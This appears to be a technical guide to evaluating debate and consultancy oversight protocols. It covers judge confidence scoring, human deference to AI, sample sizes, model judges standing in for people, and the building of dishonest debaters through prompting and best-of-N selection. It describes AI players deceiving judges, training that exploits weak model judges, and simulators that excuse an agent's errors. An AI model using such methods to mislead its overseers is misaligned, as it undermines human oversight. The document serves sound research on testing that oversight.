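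Judges can sometimes find the answer without weighing the arguments. Michael and colleagues noticed that dishonest debaters often took longer to write, so their software held back each speech until both were ready. They also let each person judge only one question per story, and they hid the players' identities until the judge had filled in the feedback form. Khan and colleagues randomised which answer came first.

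The experimenters must also decide who ends the exchange. In the story experiment, the judge did. In a third of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after switching sides, so neither debater could respond to the judge's final reasoning. The researchers suggest requiring at least one more round in both situations. In 38% of the wrong verdicts, the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater. Changing when the debate ends can't fix that, but more training might help.

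### Recording the verdict and the judge's confidence

A bare verdict treats a judge who is 51% sure the same as one who is certain. Michael and colleagues asked judges for a probability after every round, and scored them at the end of the session:

score = log₂(probability given to the right answer) − 0.05 × (number of extra rounds)

Under this rule, judges get the best average score by reporting what they really believe.

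A judge who gave each answer 50% and stopped immediately would score −1. The average score was −0.89 for human debate and −1.24 for human consultancy. Although consultancy judges were right 74% of the time, their overconfidence and the length of the sessions lowered their scores so much that they would have done better on average by answering 50% immediately, without consulting anyone.

A developer can also use judges' confidence to decide which verdicts to trust. When Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts from finished debates in which the judge was less than 75% confident, they kept 65% of the questions, and judges were right on 94% of those. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the same cutoff raised accuracy from 61% to 74% in the pooled debate data. But in the human debates that Michael and colleagues ran, judges who were at least 95% confident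 were right only 88% of the time.

Comparing judges' confidence before and after the exchange can reveal a harmful protocol. In the same 2026 experiments with Claude Opus 4.5, consultancy raised judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them more accurate. Debate raised it from 58 to 68 while accuracy improved.

The wording of the confidence question affects this kind of analysis. Several studies used a scale on which 0 means "not at all confident", but a judge who guesses between two answers has a 50% chance of being right, so 0 can't be the probability that the chosen answer is correct. Rahman and colleagues report average squared errors of 0.231 for debate and 0.335 for consultancy, which suggests that confidence tracked accuracy better after debate, but the exact values are hard to interpret if some judges used the scale to report a feeling rather than a probability.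 Asking judges for the probability that each answer is correct avoids this ambiguity.

### Deference to the AI system

People can get good results with an AI system without overseeing it. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of a set of two-choice questions and guesses the rest, while a model is right 70% of the time on every kind of question. The person alone scores 65%. If they answer the questions they know and copy the model on the others, they score 79%, which is higher than either would score alone, but they haven't evaluated any of the model's answers. The advantage over the model disappears once the model knows everything the person knows.

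Recchia and colleagues suspect that this partly explains the success of Bowman and colleagues' 2022 experiment. They reanalysed 399 attempts to answer exam questions with a model's help. People sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they got the answer right and 5.6 when they got it wrong. Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model.

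This fits the idea that people answered what they knew and deferred on the rest, but hard questions may instead have led to both longer conversations and more mistakes. On the story questions, the number of messages made no detectable difference. Participants had five minutes and couldn't finish the story, so they rarely knew an answer in advance, and something else must explain why they did well.

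To study people who know little about the subject, Recchia and colleagues asked 192 participants questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. Unaided, participants were right 55% of the time. They could then question GPT-3.5, which was right 75% of the time on its own. Half of them first read an argument by the model for each possible answer, which amounts to a one-round debate.

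After the conversation, participants who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time, and the others 69%. Neither group beat the model. But when the model was wrong, participants who had read both arguments did better than the others. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating, but oversight matters most when the model is wrong. Overall, participants who had read the arguments gave less accurate probabilities, probably because they trusted the model less and it was usually right.

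### Growing more confident in wrong answers

In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people much more time. The 106 freelancers first estimated the probability of each answer, read an answer from GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up. They all knew that the AI's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time" (in fact, 75% of the time).

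The suggestions did not help. Participants were right 73% of the time with them and 74% without, and both groups did slightly worse than someone who copied every answer from the AI. On the questions the AI got wrong, experts judged only 39% of the suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

More worryingly, researching a question made participants more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Their written explanations suggest why. Many looked for something that contradicted the AI, found nothing and took this as support. One who struggled with a legal question wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". The same thing happened in the second of the experiment's two waves, even though participants received $15 for every correct answer.

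This looks like confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. If people weigh evidence correctly, research should on average lower the log-odds they give the AI's answer on questions it gets wrong, but in this experiment the log-odds rose. It was reasonable for people who knew the AI was usually right to lean towards its answer at the start, and misleading evidence can reasonably make someone more sure of a wrong answer on a particular question. The finding rests on only 12 questions, which may have been unusually hard to check.

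Seeing the AI's answers may have held some people back. An extra group of ten people researched the same questions without seeing any AI output, and they were right 73% of the time, about as often as everyone else. But the two best scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers. Two others scored only 50% and 58%, so in a group this small the high scores may just be chance.

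Rahman and colleagues' results imply that judges in random consultancy ended up siding with the consultant in 73% of sessions. Judges whose first answer was right switched 51% of the time when the consultant wrongly contradicted them, while judges whose first answer was wrong switched 75% of the time when the consultant was right. Judges could therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent, but bad advice still persuaded them far too often.

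What judges are told about the AI's reliability is part of the protocol. Half of a random consultant's answers are wrong, so judges should start out neutral. If a model is usually right, judges who start out neutral would reject many good answers. An evaluator could tell different groups of judges different error rates and see how much their verdicts differ. A protocol that works only when judges are unusually suspicious may fail in ordinary use.

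It also helps to report how well a judge would have done by always agreeing with the AI. Recchia and colleagues suggest testing judges who know, or can guess, the AI's own answer. Debate experiments usually hide that answer, but someone checking a real system will often have seen it before the debate begins.

### Combining several judges

If individual judges are unreliable, a group might do better. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* analyzes 72 groups of three people who saw the same debate. The groups' majority verdicts were correct 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. With more weight given to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards, the best result in the study.

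These people never voted together. The researchers formed the groups afterwards from individual answers. The larger gain also comes partly from the arithmetic of majority voting. If each judge is right with probability *p* and their mistakes are independent, then:

probability that a majority of three is right = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

Majority voting lowers accuracy when individual judges are mostly wrong and raises it when they are mostly right. If individual accuracy rose from 46% to 59%, a gain of 13 percentage points, majority accuracy would rise from 44% to 63%, a gain of 19. The groups in this study showed these same gains, so the debate didn't necessarily help groups more than individuals.

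For a developer, voting still improves the final result, though it requires three verdicts instead of one. But it will make oversight worse on questions that mislead most judges. In another condition, groups of two to four people talked for three to ten minutes after reading a debate, and this didn't improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

### How many verdicts a study needs

An evaluator should work out the sample size before recruiting anyone. To compare two accuracies, *p*₁ and *p*₂, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, the number of independent verdicts needed for each protocol is roughly:

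*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Distinguishing 84% accuracy from 74% takes about 256 verdicts per protocol. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the required sample, so distinguishing 84% from 79% takes about 940.

Michael and colleagues compared 154 human debates with 96 human consultancies. A study of that size would detect a true difference of ten points less than half the time. Their result was significant (p = 0.04), but the plausible range for the true difference runs from almost nothing to about 21 points. Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they find. Here, an observed difference had to be about ten points to be significant, so if debate's true advantage were five points, any significant result in its favour would have made it look at least twice as large.

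The formula assumes that verdicts are independent, but verdicts from the same person are correlated because a careful judge tends to be right each time. If each person gives *m* verdicts under one protocol and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the evaluator has to multiply the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. The table assumes ρ = 0.1 and the same comparison of 84% with 74%.

| Verdicts per person | Verdicts needed per protocol | People needed per protocol |
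|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 256 |
| 10 | 487 | 49 |
| 47 | 1,434 | 31 |

Using the same judges repeatedly reduces recruitment and training but requires many more verdicts. The increase is smaller if each person works under both protocols, because a careful judge then raises the accuracy of both. Some increase remains, since some people may benefit from debate more than others.

Reusing questions causes the same problem, and it may be worse. In a study by Recchia and colleagues, the spread in the probability given to the right answer, measured in log-odds, was about three times as large between questions as between people. Khan and colleagues collected 953 test verdicts from 21 judges on the same 47 questions. Recruiting more judges would have shown more precisely how debate works on those questions, but very little about how it works on others.

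Cost limits what an evaluator can do about this. Recchia and colleagues paid $17.50 per question for 20 minutes of research. At that rate, detecting a ten-point difference with independent verdicts would cost about $9,000, and a five-point difference about $33,000, not counting recruitment and training. An evaluator can also run out of good questions before running out of money. Khan and colleagues had 200 questions for human judges, but they would have needed 256 to give every judge in a condition a different question.

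## Using a model in place of the human judge

Most experiments on oversight protocols use a language model as the judge to avoid the cost of human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* analyses 507 verdicts from people and more than 75,000 from models. A model can also judge the same debate under many sets of rules without remembering earlier attempts, which makes it easier to see the effect of changing the rules. Training needs far more verdicts than people can supply. At the $17.50 per question that Recchia and colleagues paid, 100,000 verdicts would cost $1.75 million.

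An evaluator needs to know different things about a model judge depending on its role. If a developer plans to train on the model's verdicts, the model is the real judge, so it has to be accurate and hard to fool, but it needn't resemble a person. If the model stands in for people, the experiment depends on it making mistakes where people would. A model that is right as often as people but wrong about different debates could make a protocol look safe when people would be easy to mislead.

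### Model judges in earlier debate experiments

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues used models in place of human judges. When the experimenters assigned the consultant's answer at random, judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every type of task. Earlier work had shown this only for questions about stories. When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate had mixed results compared with the judge answering alone.

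The researchers suspected that the judges were partly responsible. Developers fine-tune models to answer questions directly and choose their methods using benchmarks in the same format, so the models may be unfamiliar with judging debates. Some of the judges' behaviour fits this explanation. They often favoured an answer because of its position, more so in debate than in other protocols. Asking them to reason step by step before giving a verdict either made no difference to their accuracy or lowered it. People might not have these weaknesses, and Kenton and colleagues named the lack of human judges as a limitation.

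Khan and colleagues used both human and model judges. Debate beat consultancy with either, but people were more accurate than the model judges under every protocol. Results from the model judges alone would therefore have ranked the two protocols correctly, but would have been misleading about the effect of letting the judge ask questions during a debate, which lowered only the models' accuracy.

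### When a critic helps a model judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examines why debate helps some model judges and not others. In its debates, the critic could agree or disagree with the proposer's solution, and the judge could see the whole problem. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 abstract puzzles about coloured grids.

The table shows how much the judge's macro-F1 (the average of its scores for right and wrong solutions) changed when the researchers added a critic to open consultancy. It also shows how often judges who reached a correct verdict had checked the solution themselves, according to a review of the transcripts.

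| Players | Judge | Change in macro-F1 (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

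Debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the last two pairings, the critic was about as good as the judge, and judges checked less once they had a critic's claims to read. The players in all five pairings were better at checking solutions than at writing them, so that alone wasn't enough.

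Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether either one would be enough alone. The successful pairings used the most capable models, and some other difference between strong and weak models could explain the result. Still, an evaluator can test both conditions before a large experiment by having the critic and the judge classify the same solutions separately and then reading a sample of verdicts. If a model judge fails the test, a null result with that judge is weak evidence about whether debate would help people.

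In the successful pairings, judges who saw the critique scored within three points of the critic. That is a good result when the critic gives its honest opinion, as it was free to do here, but it does not show how well these judges would score with a critic trained to win.

A model judge's verdicts also depend on how its instructions are worded. With a simpler prompt, debate's 14-point gain over consultancy for the larger Qwen pairing shrank to 7.3 points because the judge did better in consultancy. About half of the apparent gain had therefore come from a prompt that disadvantaged consultancy. The prompt is part of what the evaluator is testing, so changing it mid-study effectively changes the judge.

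### The same debates before people and models

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* compares human and model judges more directly. Model judges answered the same kind of questions as the people did, before and after reading a debate between copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and their results differed widely.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | Significant at 5%? |
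|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Over about 200 debates each, GPT-5.2 gained only around 11 correct verdicts and Claude Sonnet 4 lost only around 12, a loss that could be chance (p = 0.068). But an evaluator who had tested only GPT-5.2 would have concluded that debate helps, and one who had tested only Claude Sonnet 4 might have abandoned it. Both models started at about 85% accuracy, so an evaluator could not have used initial accuracy to tell which would better predict the results with human judges.

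The models probably started so high because they had learned the relevant facts in training. People could learn something new from a debate, but most of the models had little left to learn. Some of the judges were also nearly as capable as the debaters.

To give the models more room to improve, the researchers instructed half of the model judges to hold a true general belief about each subject and the other half to hold a false one. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1%, but GPT-5.2's hardly changed. Among judges with the false belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 16.7% to 5.6%, whereas people who actually held the false belief had improved. The researchers also told the models to revise the belief if given strong enough reasons, so GPT-5.2's fall may reflect how it handled conflicting instructions, not how it weighs arguments. Either way, telling the model what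 to believe didn't make it respond to a debate as a person with that belief would.

### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

A model can match human judges' average accuracy and still disagree with them on many individual claims, so similar accuracy doesn't show that it can replace them. After debates about COVID-19, Rahman and colleagues found that human judges were right 70.1% of the time and GPT-4o 69.8%. But when they reran the claims that people had judged, GPT-4o gave the same verdict as the person in only 67.9% of cases.

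If the two accuracy figures apply to the same cases, the person and the model were both right in about 54% of cases and both wrong in 14%. Only the person was right in 16%, and only the model in another 16%, so the model was right in more than half of the cases that people got wrong. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, is about 0.24. Two people would also disagree sometimes, but we have no figure for how often a second person would have matched the first.

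In consultancy, GPT-4o matched the human verdict 52.2% of the time, which is not detectably better than chance. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, was as accurate as people in debates, but when it was the judge, debate appeared 19 percentage points better than consultancy, compared with 10 points for human judges. An evaluator who had compared Qwen2.5-7B with people only in debates would have trusted it and overestimated debate's advantage.

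Rahman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs of the human participants. Its accuracy in debates rose to as much as 78.5%, but its agreement with people didn't improve (66.1%). The researchers suggest that these judges might make better overseers than the people they imitated. They would be worse stand-ins, though, because a test that used them would miss some of the mistakes that people make.

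The same pattern appears when people and AI agents answer questions themselves. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) tested both on 500 questions about collections of documents. Their overall accuracy was similar, but kappa between people and each agent, based on which questions they got right, was only 0.06 to 0.24. Most models reliably answered 24 of the 86 questions that people got wrong.

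People and models may also find different arguments persuasive, which matters more for debate. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used posts from a Reddit forum where people explain an opinion and publicly acknowledge any reply that changes their mind. Eight models played the original poster and decided whether each reply had persuaded them. Their agreement with the posters' real reactions, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.08 to 0.18.

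Longer replies and replies with links persuaded both people and models. But people responded better to replies that introduced new content, while models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post. Confident wording helped with people and had no detectable effect on models. Testing with a model judge might therefore make a debater that bluffs confidently seem less dangerous than it would be with a human judge. The low kappa may partly reflect the difficulty of the task, since another person might also struggle to guess what changed a stranger's mind. But the models agreed with one another much more than any of them agreed with the posters, which suggests that they share a way of judging arguments that differs from people's.

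For this reason, adding more models is a poor substitute for adding people. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) compares 32 models' answers with human answers on three datasets that ask what follows from a short text or what best explains it. All 32 models disagreed with the human answer on 38 items in one dataset, 8 in another and 4 in the third. If their errors had been independent, even one such item would have been unlikely. Some of these items may be hard, but a majority vote would fail on them either way. The majority vote beat the best single model on only one of the three datasets.

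### Evidence from simulated users

Researchers have compared models with people more extensively in a related field, where models play the users of AI agents. These experiments are relevant because simulated users, like judges, have to notice bad work and refuse to accept it. But the models' errors may be larger or smaller in debate, because a simulated user mainly makes requests and reacts to the results, and the agent is trying to help rather than to win an argument.

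Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, reran all 165 tasks of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, with 451 people in place of the usual simulated customers. They compared 31 simulators with these people on an index from 0 to 100 that combines conversational behaviour, the agent's success rate and ratings of the agent. The best simulator scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Simulated customers were too cooperative and tended to change course without complaining when the agent made a mistake, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people.

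The ratings are the part of that study closest to judging. GPT-5.1's overall ratings were too high by 18% of the scale. An equally lenient debate judge would accept too many wrong solutions. Choosing a stronger model may not solve the problem because, outside the GPT series, more capable models weren't reliably better at imitating people.

Averages can hide such errors. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 of the benchmark's shopping tasks so that an agent's success rate with a simulated customer would average 50%. With American participants, the average was 45.2%. But at individual levels of difficulty, the two rates differed by 15.1 percentage points on average. On the hardest tasks, which the agent had always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people.

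Part of that gap is probably an artefact of how the researchers chose the hardest tasks. They classed a task as hardest if the agent failed in all five simulated runs, and some of those failures must have been bad luck that wouldn't recur even with the same simulator. Bad luck can't easily explain why the error was larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English (20.3 points) than for speakers of Standard American English (11.7), because both groups did the same tasks. The agent's success rate also depended on the simulator. On the full set of shopping tasks, it was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

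Existing checks on simulators miss some serious faults. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (November 2026), Zhou, Hsu and colleagues introduced ten faults into simulated users and tried to detect them with three published evaluation suites. The suites detected six, five and six of them. None detected a simulated user instructed to favour one agent by excusing its errors and praising its work, although this changed the agents' rankings. The suites' combined scores rose when simulators were instructed to approve broken work. The researchers' own suite detected all ten faults, but they designed it with these failures in mind, so it may perform worse on other faults.

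A debate judge could also favour models from its own family. Kenton and colleagues noticed in 2024 that two judges from Google's Gemini family rated GPT-3.5 as a less persuasive debater than its general ability suggested, and wondered whether the judges favoured arguments from Gemini models. When two copies of one model debate, such a bias helps both sides equally. But it could distort a comparison between different debaters, or make a judge too likely to accept arguments from a consultant in its own family.

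The experiment closest to judging, among these, tests whether people trust an AI system's answer. In the original study, Rel-A.I., 50 people saw the beginning of an answer, worded with more or less confidence, and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) gave the same choice to open models with up to 72 billion parameters.

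Under Wang and Hu's more controlled method, the best model's reliance rates were wrong by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Its estimates of how much reliance differed between subjects, such as mathematics and law, were wrong by 8.3 points. Wang and Hu calculate that repeating the study with 50 new people would give an error of about 3.5 points. Assuming no difference between subjects would give an error of 4.6 points, so the model's estimates were less accurate than that assumption. Another model's rates put the 15 combinations of subject and wording in much the same order as people's did (a correlation of 0.87), but were wrong by 30.9 points. A model judge might similarly rank protocols correctly while giving a poor estimate of the difference between them. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

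### Checking a model judge against people

An evaluator can check whether a model can stand in for human judges by comparing their verdicts on part of the experiment. The sample should be random and include every protocol under comparison, since a model that matches people in debate may not match them in consultancy. At least two people should independently judge each sampled question, because agreement between people is a reasonable target for the model. If judges only read, the people and the model can judge identical transcripts. If judges can ask questions during the exchange, each judge needs a separate exchange, and the evaluator can only compare verdicts on the same sampled question.

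The evaluator should compare the model's judgments with the person's item by item, counting for each protocol the cases in which both were right, both were wrong, or only one was right. Exchanges in which the dishonest player fooled people are worth examining separately, because a model that resists most of those arguments will make the protocol look safer than it is for people.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) introduced a statistical test of whether a model can replace a human annotator, using a modest number of human labels. The test requires the same people to label every item. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws a few human verdicts for each item, replaces one of them with the model's, and checks that agreement within the group doesn't fall by more than a set margin. About 100 items are often enough.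 Passing shows that the model preserves what the human judges have in common, including their shared mistakes, as a stand-in should, but it doesn't show that either the people or the model are right.

The sample can also correct the model's average. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes a method called prediction-powered inference, which subtracts the model's average error on the shared items:

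corrected accuracy = *p* − (1/*m*) Σⱼ (*M*ⱼ − *H*ⱼ)

Here *p* is the model's accuracy on the exchanges that only it judged, and *m* is the number of exchanges that people also judged. *M*ⱼ is 1 if the model was right about exchange *j* and 0 if not, and *H*ⱼ is the same for the person. Suppose only the model judges 2,000 debates, and it is right in 80% of them. On 100 others that people also judge, the model is right 79 times and people are right 72 times. The corrected estimate of people's accuracy is then 73%.

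The correction removes the bias but may add noise. With the COVID-19 figures and a very large number of model verdicts, the variance of the corrected estimate would be about 0.32/*m*, compared with 0.21/*m* for the human verdicts alone, so the evaluator would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the model. When the model and the human judges are both about 70% accurate, the model's verdicts improve precision only if they match the human verdicts in more than about 79% of cases.

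A refinement gives the model's verdicts less weight when they are uninformative. Even with the best possible weight, adding unlimited GPT-4o verdicts to 100 human verdicts would help only about as much as adding six more human verdicts. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) sets a minimum of 15 human labels for such corrections, because earlier work found that the corrections can do worse than ordinary statistics when human labels are very scarce.

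The evaluator needs people to judge new exchanges after the players have been through selection or training, and preferably at several points along the way. The model judge's agreement with people at the start of an experiment applies only to the arguments the players made then, and players that learn to win over the model may use arguments that don't work on people. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), scores from the small judges used in training kept rising while those from a stronger reference model fell, and *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that training exploited weaker judges sooner. The model judge's version and prompt should stay fixed so that any change in agreement comes from the players.

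If the model and people agree on 80% of a sample of 100 exchanges, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, so a drop of five points would probably go unnoticed. A trick that appears in 1% of exchanges has a 37% chance of not appearing in the sample. The evaluator can partly make up for this by also having people judge exchanges that look suspicious, such as those in which a trained player won with an argument it never used before training. The evaluator should leave these exchanges out of the averages, which are valid only for the random sample.

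## Building a dishonest opponent without training one

An evaluation of a protocol is only as demanding as its most capable dishonest player. If that player lies badly, even a careless judge will look reliable. The most direct way to get a capable player is to train one to win the verdict, but training is expensive and easy to misconfigure. Evaluators can learn a good deal beforehand from experiments that leave the model's weights unchanged.

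The simplest of these experiments runs the protocol with untrained players and calculates statistics, such as the judge's accuracy or the correlation between a proposer's reward and whether its solution is right. These statistics show which behaviour training would reward at the start, but not where training would lead, because the players change as they learn.

Repeated sampling approximates some of that learning. The experimenter draws many outputs for each player and gives more weight to the ones that win. This can reveal that the judge prefers a certain kind of wrong answer, provided the model already produces such answers occasionally. Prompt optimisation repeatedly rewrites a player's instructions and keeps the versions that win. It can find a strategy that works on many questions, but training might find a different one, because it changes the model's weights rather than its prompt.

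### Models that argue badly for false answers

Most debate experiments create a dishonest player by telling a model which answer to defend. In Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues' benchmark software, the honest and dishonest agents differ only in the answer the experimenter gives them. The researchers acknowledge that their results, like those of earlier debate experiments, depend on the assumption that models can simulate misaligned behaviour "reasonably well".

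GPT-4 didn't manage this in the story experiment, where it rarely fooled judges as a consultant. Judges did worse when it defended the right answer, and were correct only 74% of the time. Michael and colleagues suggest that a clumsy lie, or a good argument for the other side that the judge drew out of the consultant, was strong evidence that the consultant was defending the wrong answer. An honest consultant couldn't prove its honesty as convincingly, so some doubt remained. If GPT-4 had fooled judges as often as the human consultants did, all else equal, accuracy with GPT-4 consultants would have been about 67% instead of 80%.

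Khan and colleagues noticed that models acting as debaters and consultants often conceded when they had to argue for the wrong answer. To reduce this, the researchers reworked the prompts and used the most plausible wrong answer to each question, which the stories usually left some room to defend. This makes the dishonest model more capable, but it limits the results to falsehoods that are fairly easy to defend.

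Two debaters can also end up agreeing without either one conceding. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* anticipates that models trained to be truthful might express the same position in different words. The researchers therefore required each debater to argue consistently with a general claim about the subject. For instance, a debater who defends a false statement about American policy on supersonic flight has to argue throughout as if supersonic aircraft had never existed. The rule keeps the debaters in disagreement, but it also prevents the dishonest one from admitting most of the truth and misleading the judge about one detail, which may be the more effective way to lie.

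A model may also believe the wrong answer, in which case defending it isn't lying. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) measured models' beliefs before holding any debates. They put 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions to four models, asked each question five times and again in different words, and kept the 145 on which every model gave consistent answers. The models were more persuasive when they defended the position they had favoured. But another model compared the arguments each debater had written for and against its own belief, and rated the arguments against the belief higher, especially for clarity and relevance.

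An evaluator therefore can't judge a liar's ability by how well it writes. The result is also weaker as evidence that lying is hard, because the judge was itself a language model and may have shared the debaters' opinions. Carro and colleagues note that the judge's own beliefs may have influenced the verdicts.

Reporting honest and dishonest sessions separately is an easy way to check how capable a prompted liar is. If judges do better against the liar than with the honest player, as they did with GPT-4, the experiment provides little evidence about how well the protocol would work against a capable liar.

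### Selecting the most persuasive output

Best-of-N sampling can make a prompted liar more persuasive. Khan and colleagues sampled up to 32 versions of each argument and had a model that couldn't read the story choose the most persuasive. In consultancy, this helped consultants arguing for wrong answers the most. The researchers suggest that the models already argued well for right answers, so extra samples mainly gave them a chance to try deceptive approaches. GPT-4-Turbo stopped improving after 16 samples, but the researchers also made its outputs more random when moving from 16 to 32, so 16 may not be the limit.

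Best-of-N can stand in for training only if the two have similar effects on accuracy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compared them by optimising a model against an imperfect reward model and scoring the results with a more reliable one. The relationship between the two scores was similar for best-of-N and reinforcement learning, and with both methods too much optimisation eventually lowered the more reliable score.

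The usual measure of how far optimisation has moved a model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved an upper limit on it for best-of-*n*:

divergence ≤ log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

With natural logarithms, the limit is 1.40 for 10 samples and 2.05 for 20. The true divergence can be much lower, although many researchers had treated this formula as exact. If a model has only two possible outputs, each equally likely, the divergence never exceeds 0.69, however many samples the experimenter draws. An evaluator therefore can't tell from the number of samples alone how much optimisation pressure a test applied, and should also report how much the player's win rate rose.

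*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found that one formula fits both best-of-N and another way of reweighting a model's outputs. Performance grows roughly in proportion to √min(log *M*, *K*), where *K* is the divergence and *M* is the number of human or model comparisons used to train the reward model. Further optimisation stops helping once *K* reaches log *M*.

Neither of these scaling studies included an opponent, so they are better evidence that best-of-N can replace training one player against a judge than that it can replace training two players against each other. Khan and colleagues' version has a similar weakness, because they filled in the opponent's turn with a placeholder when choosing a debater's argument, so the selection didn't favour arguments that could withstand a reply.

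### A tree of solutions, critiques and rebuttals

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment published a nested form of best-of-N that selects each player's outputs in light of the other's replies. For each question, the procedure works as follows:

1. Sample *N* solutions from the proposer, *M* critiques of each solution and several rebuttals to each critique.
2. Show the judge every combination of a solution, a critique and a rebuttal, and record the probability that it accepts the solution.
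3. For each critique, give more weight to the rebuttals with high scores, and calculate the average score with those weights.
4. For each solution, give more weight to the critiques with low scores, and again calculate the weighted average.
5. Give more weight to the solutions with high averages, and add up the weights of the correct ones. The total is the proposer's accuracy.

The weights come from the rank of each output. Suppose the pool holds *N* solutions with different scores, and *r* is a solution's rank, where 1 is the lowest and *N* the highest. If the proposer draws *n* solutions at random, with replacement, and keeps the best, the probability that it keeps the solution with rank *r* is:

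P(*r*) = (*r*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ

The first term is the probability that no draw ranks above *r*. The second is the probability that every draw ranks below *r*. Their difference is the probability that the best draw has exactly rank *r*. Beirami and colleagues prove the equivalent formula for a model's full range of outputs. For the critic, the ranking is reversed, so the critique with the lowest score has the highest rank.

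One pool is enough to calculate the result for any *n*, and the experimenter can change the selection for the proposer and the critic independently. In an invented example without rebuttals, solution A is correct, B is wrong but well presented, and C is wrong and clumsy. Each has two critiques. The numbers are the judge's probability that the solution is right, and the last two columns show the average probability with an unselected critic and with a best-of-2 critic.

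| Solution | No critique | Critique 1 | Critique 2 | Unselected critic | Best-of-2 critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.525 |
| B (wrong) | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| C (wrong) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.225 |

With two critiques, a best-of-2 critic uses the more damaging one with probability 1 − (1/2)² = 3/4. For B, this gives 3/4 × 0.10 + 1/4 × 0.70 = 0.25.

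If the proposer uses best-of-3, the formula gives the top solution a weight of 1 − (2/3)³ = 19/27, the middle one 7/27 and the bottom one 1/27. Without a critic, B ranks first and A second, so the proposer's answer is correct 7/27 of the time. With either critic, A ranks first, so the answer is correct 19/27 of the time.

| Proposer | Critic | Proposer wins | Proposer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
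| No selection | None | 57% | 33% |
| Best-of-3 | None | 73% | 26% |
| Best-of-3 | Unselected | 50% | 70% |
| Best-of-3 | Best-of-2 | 44% | 70% |

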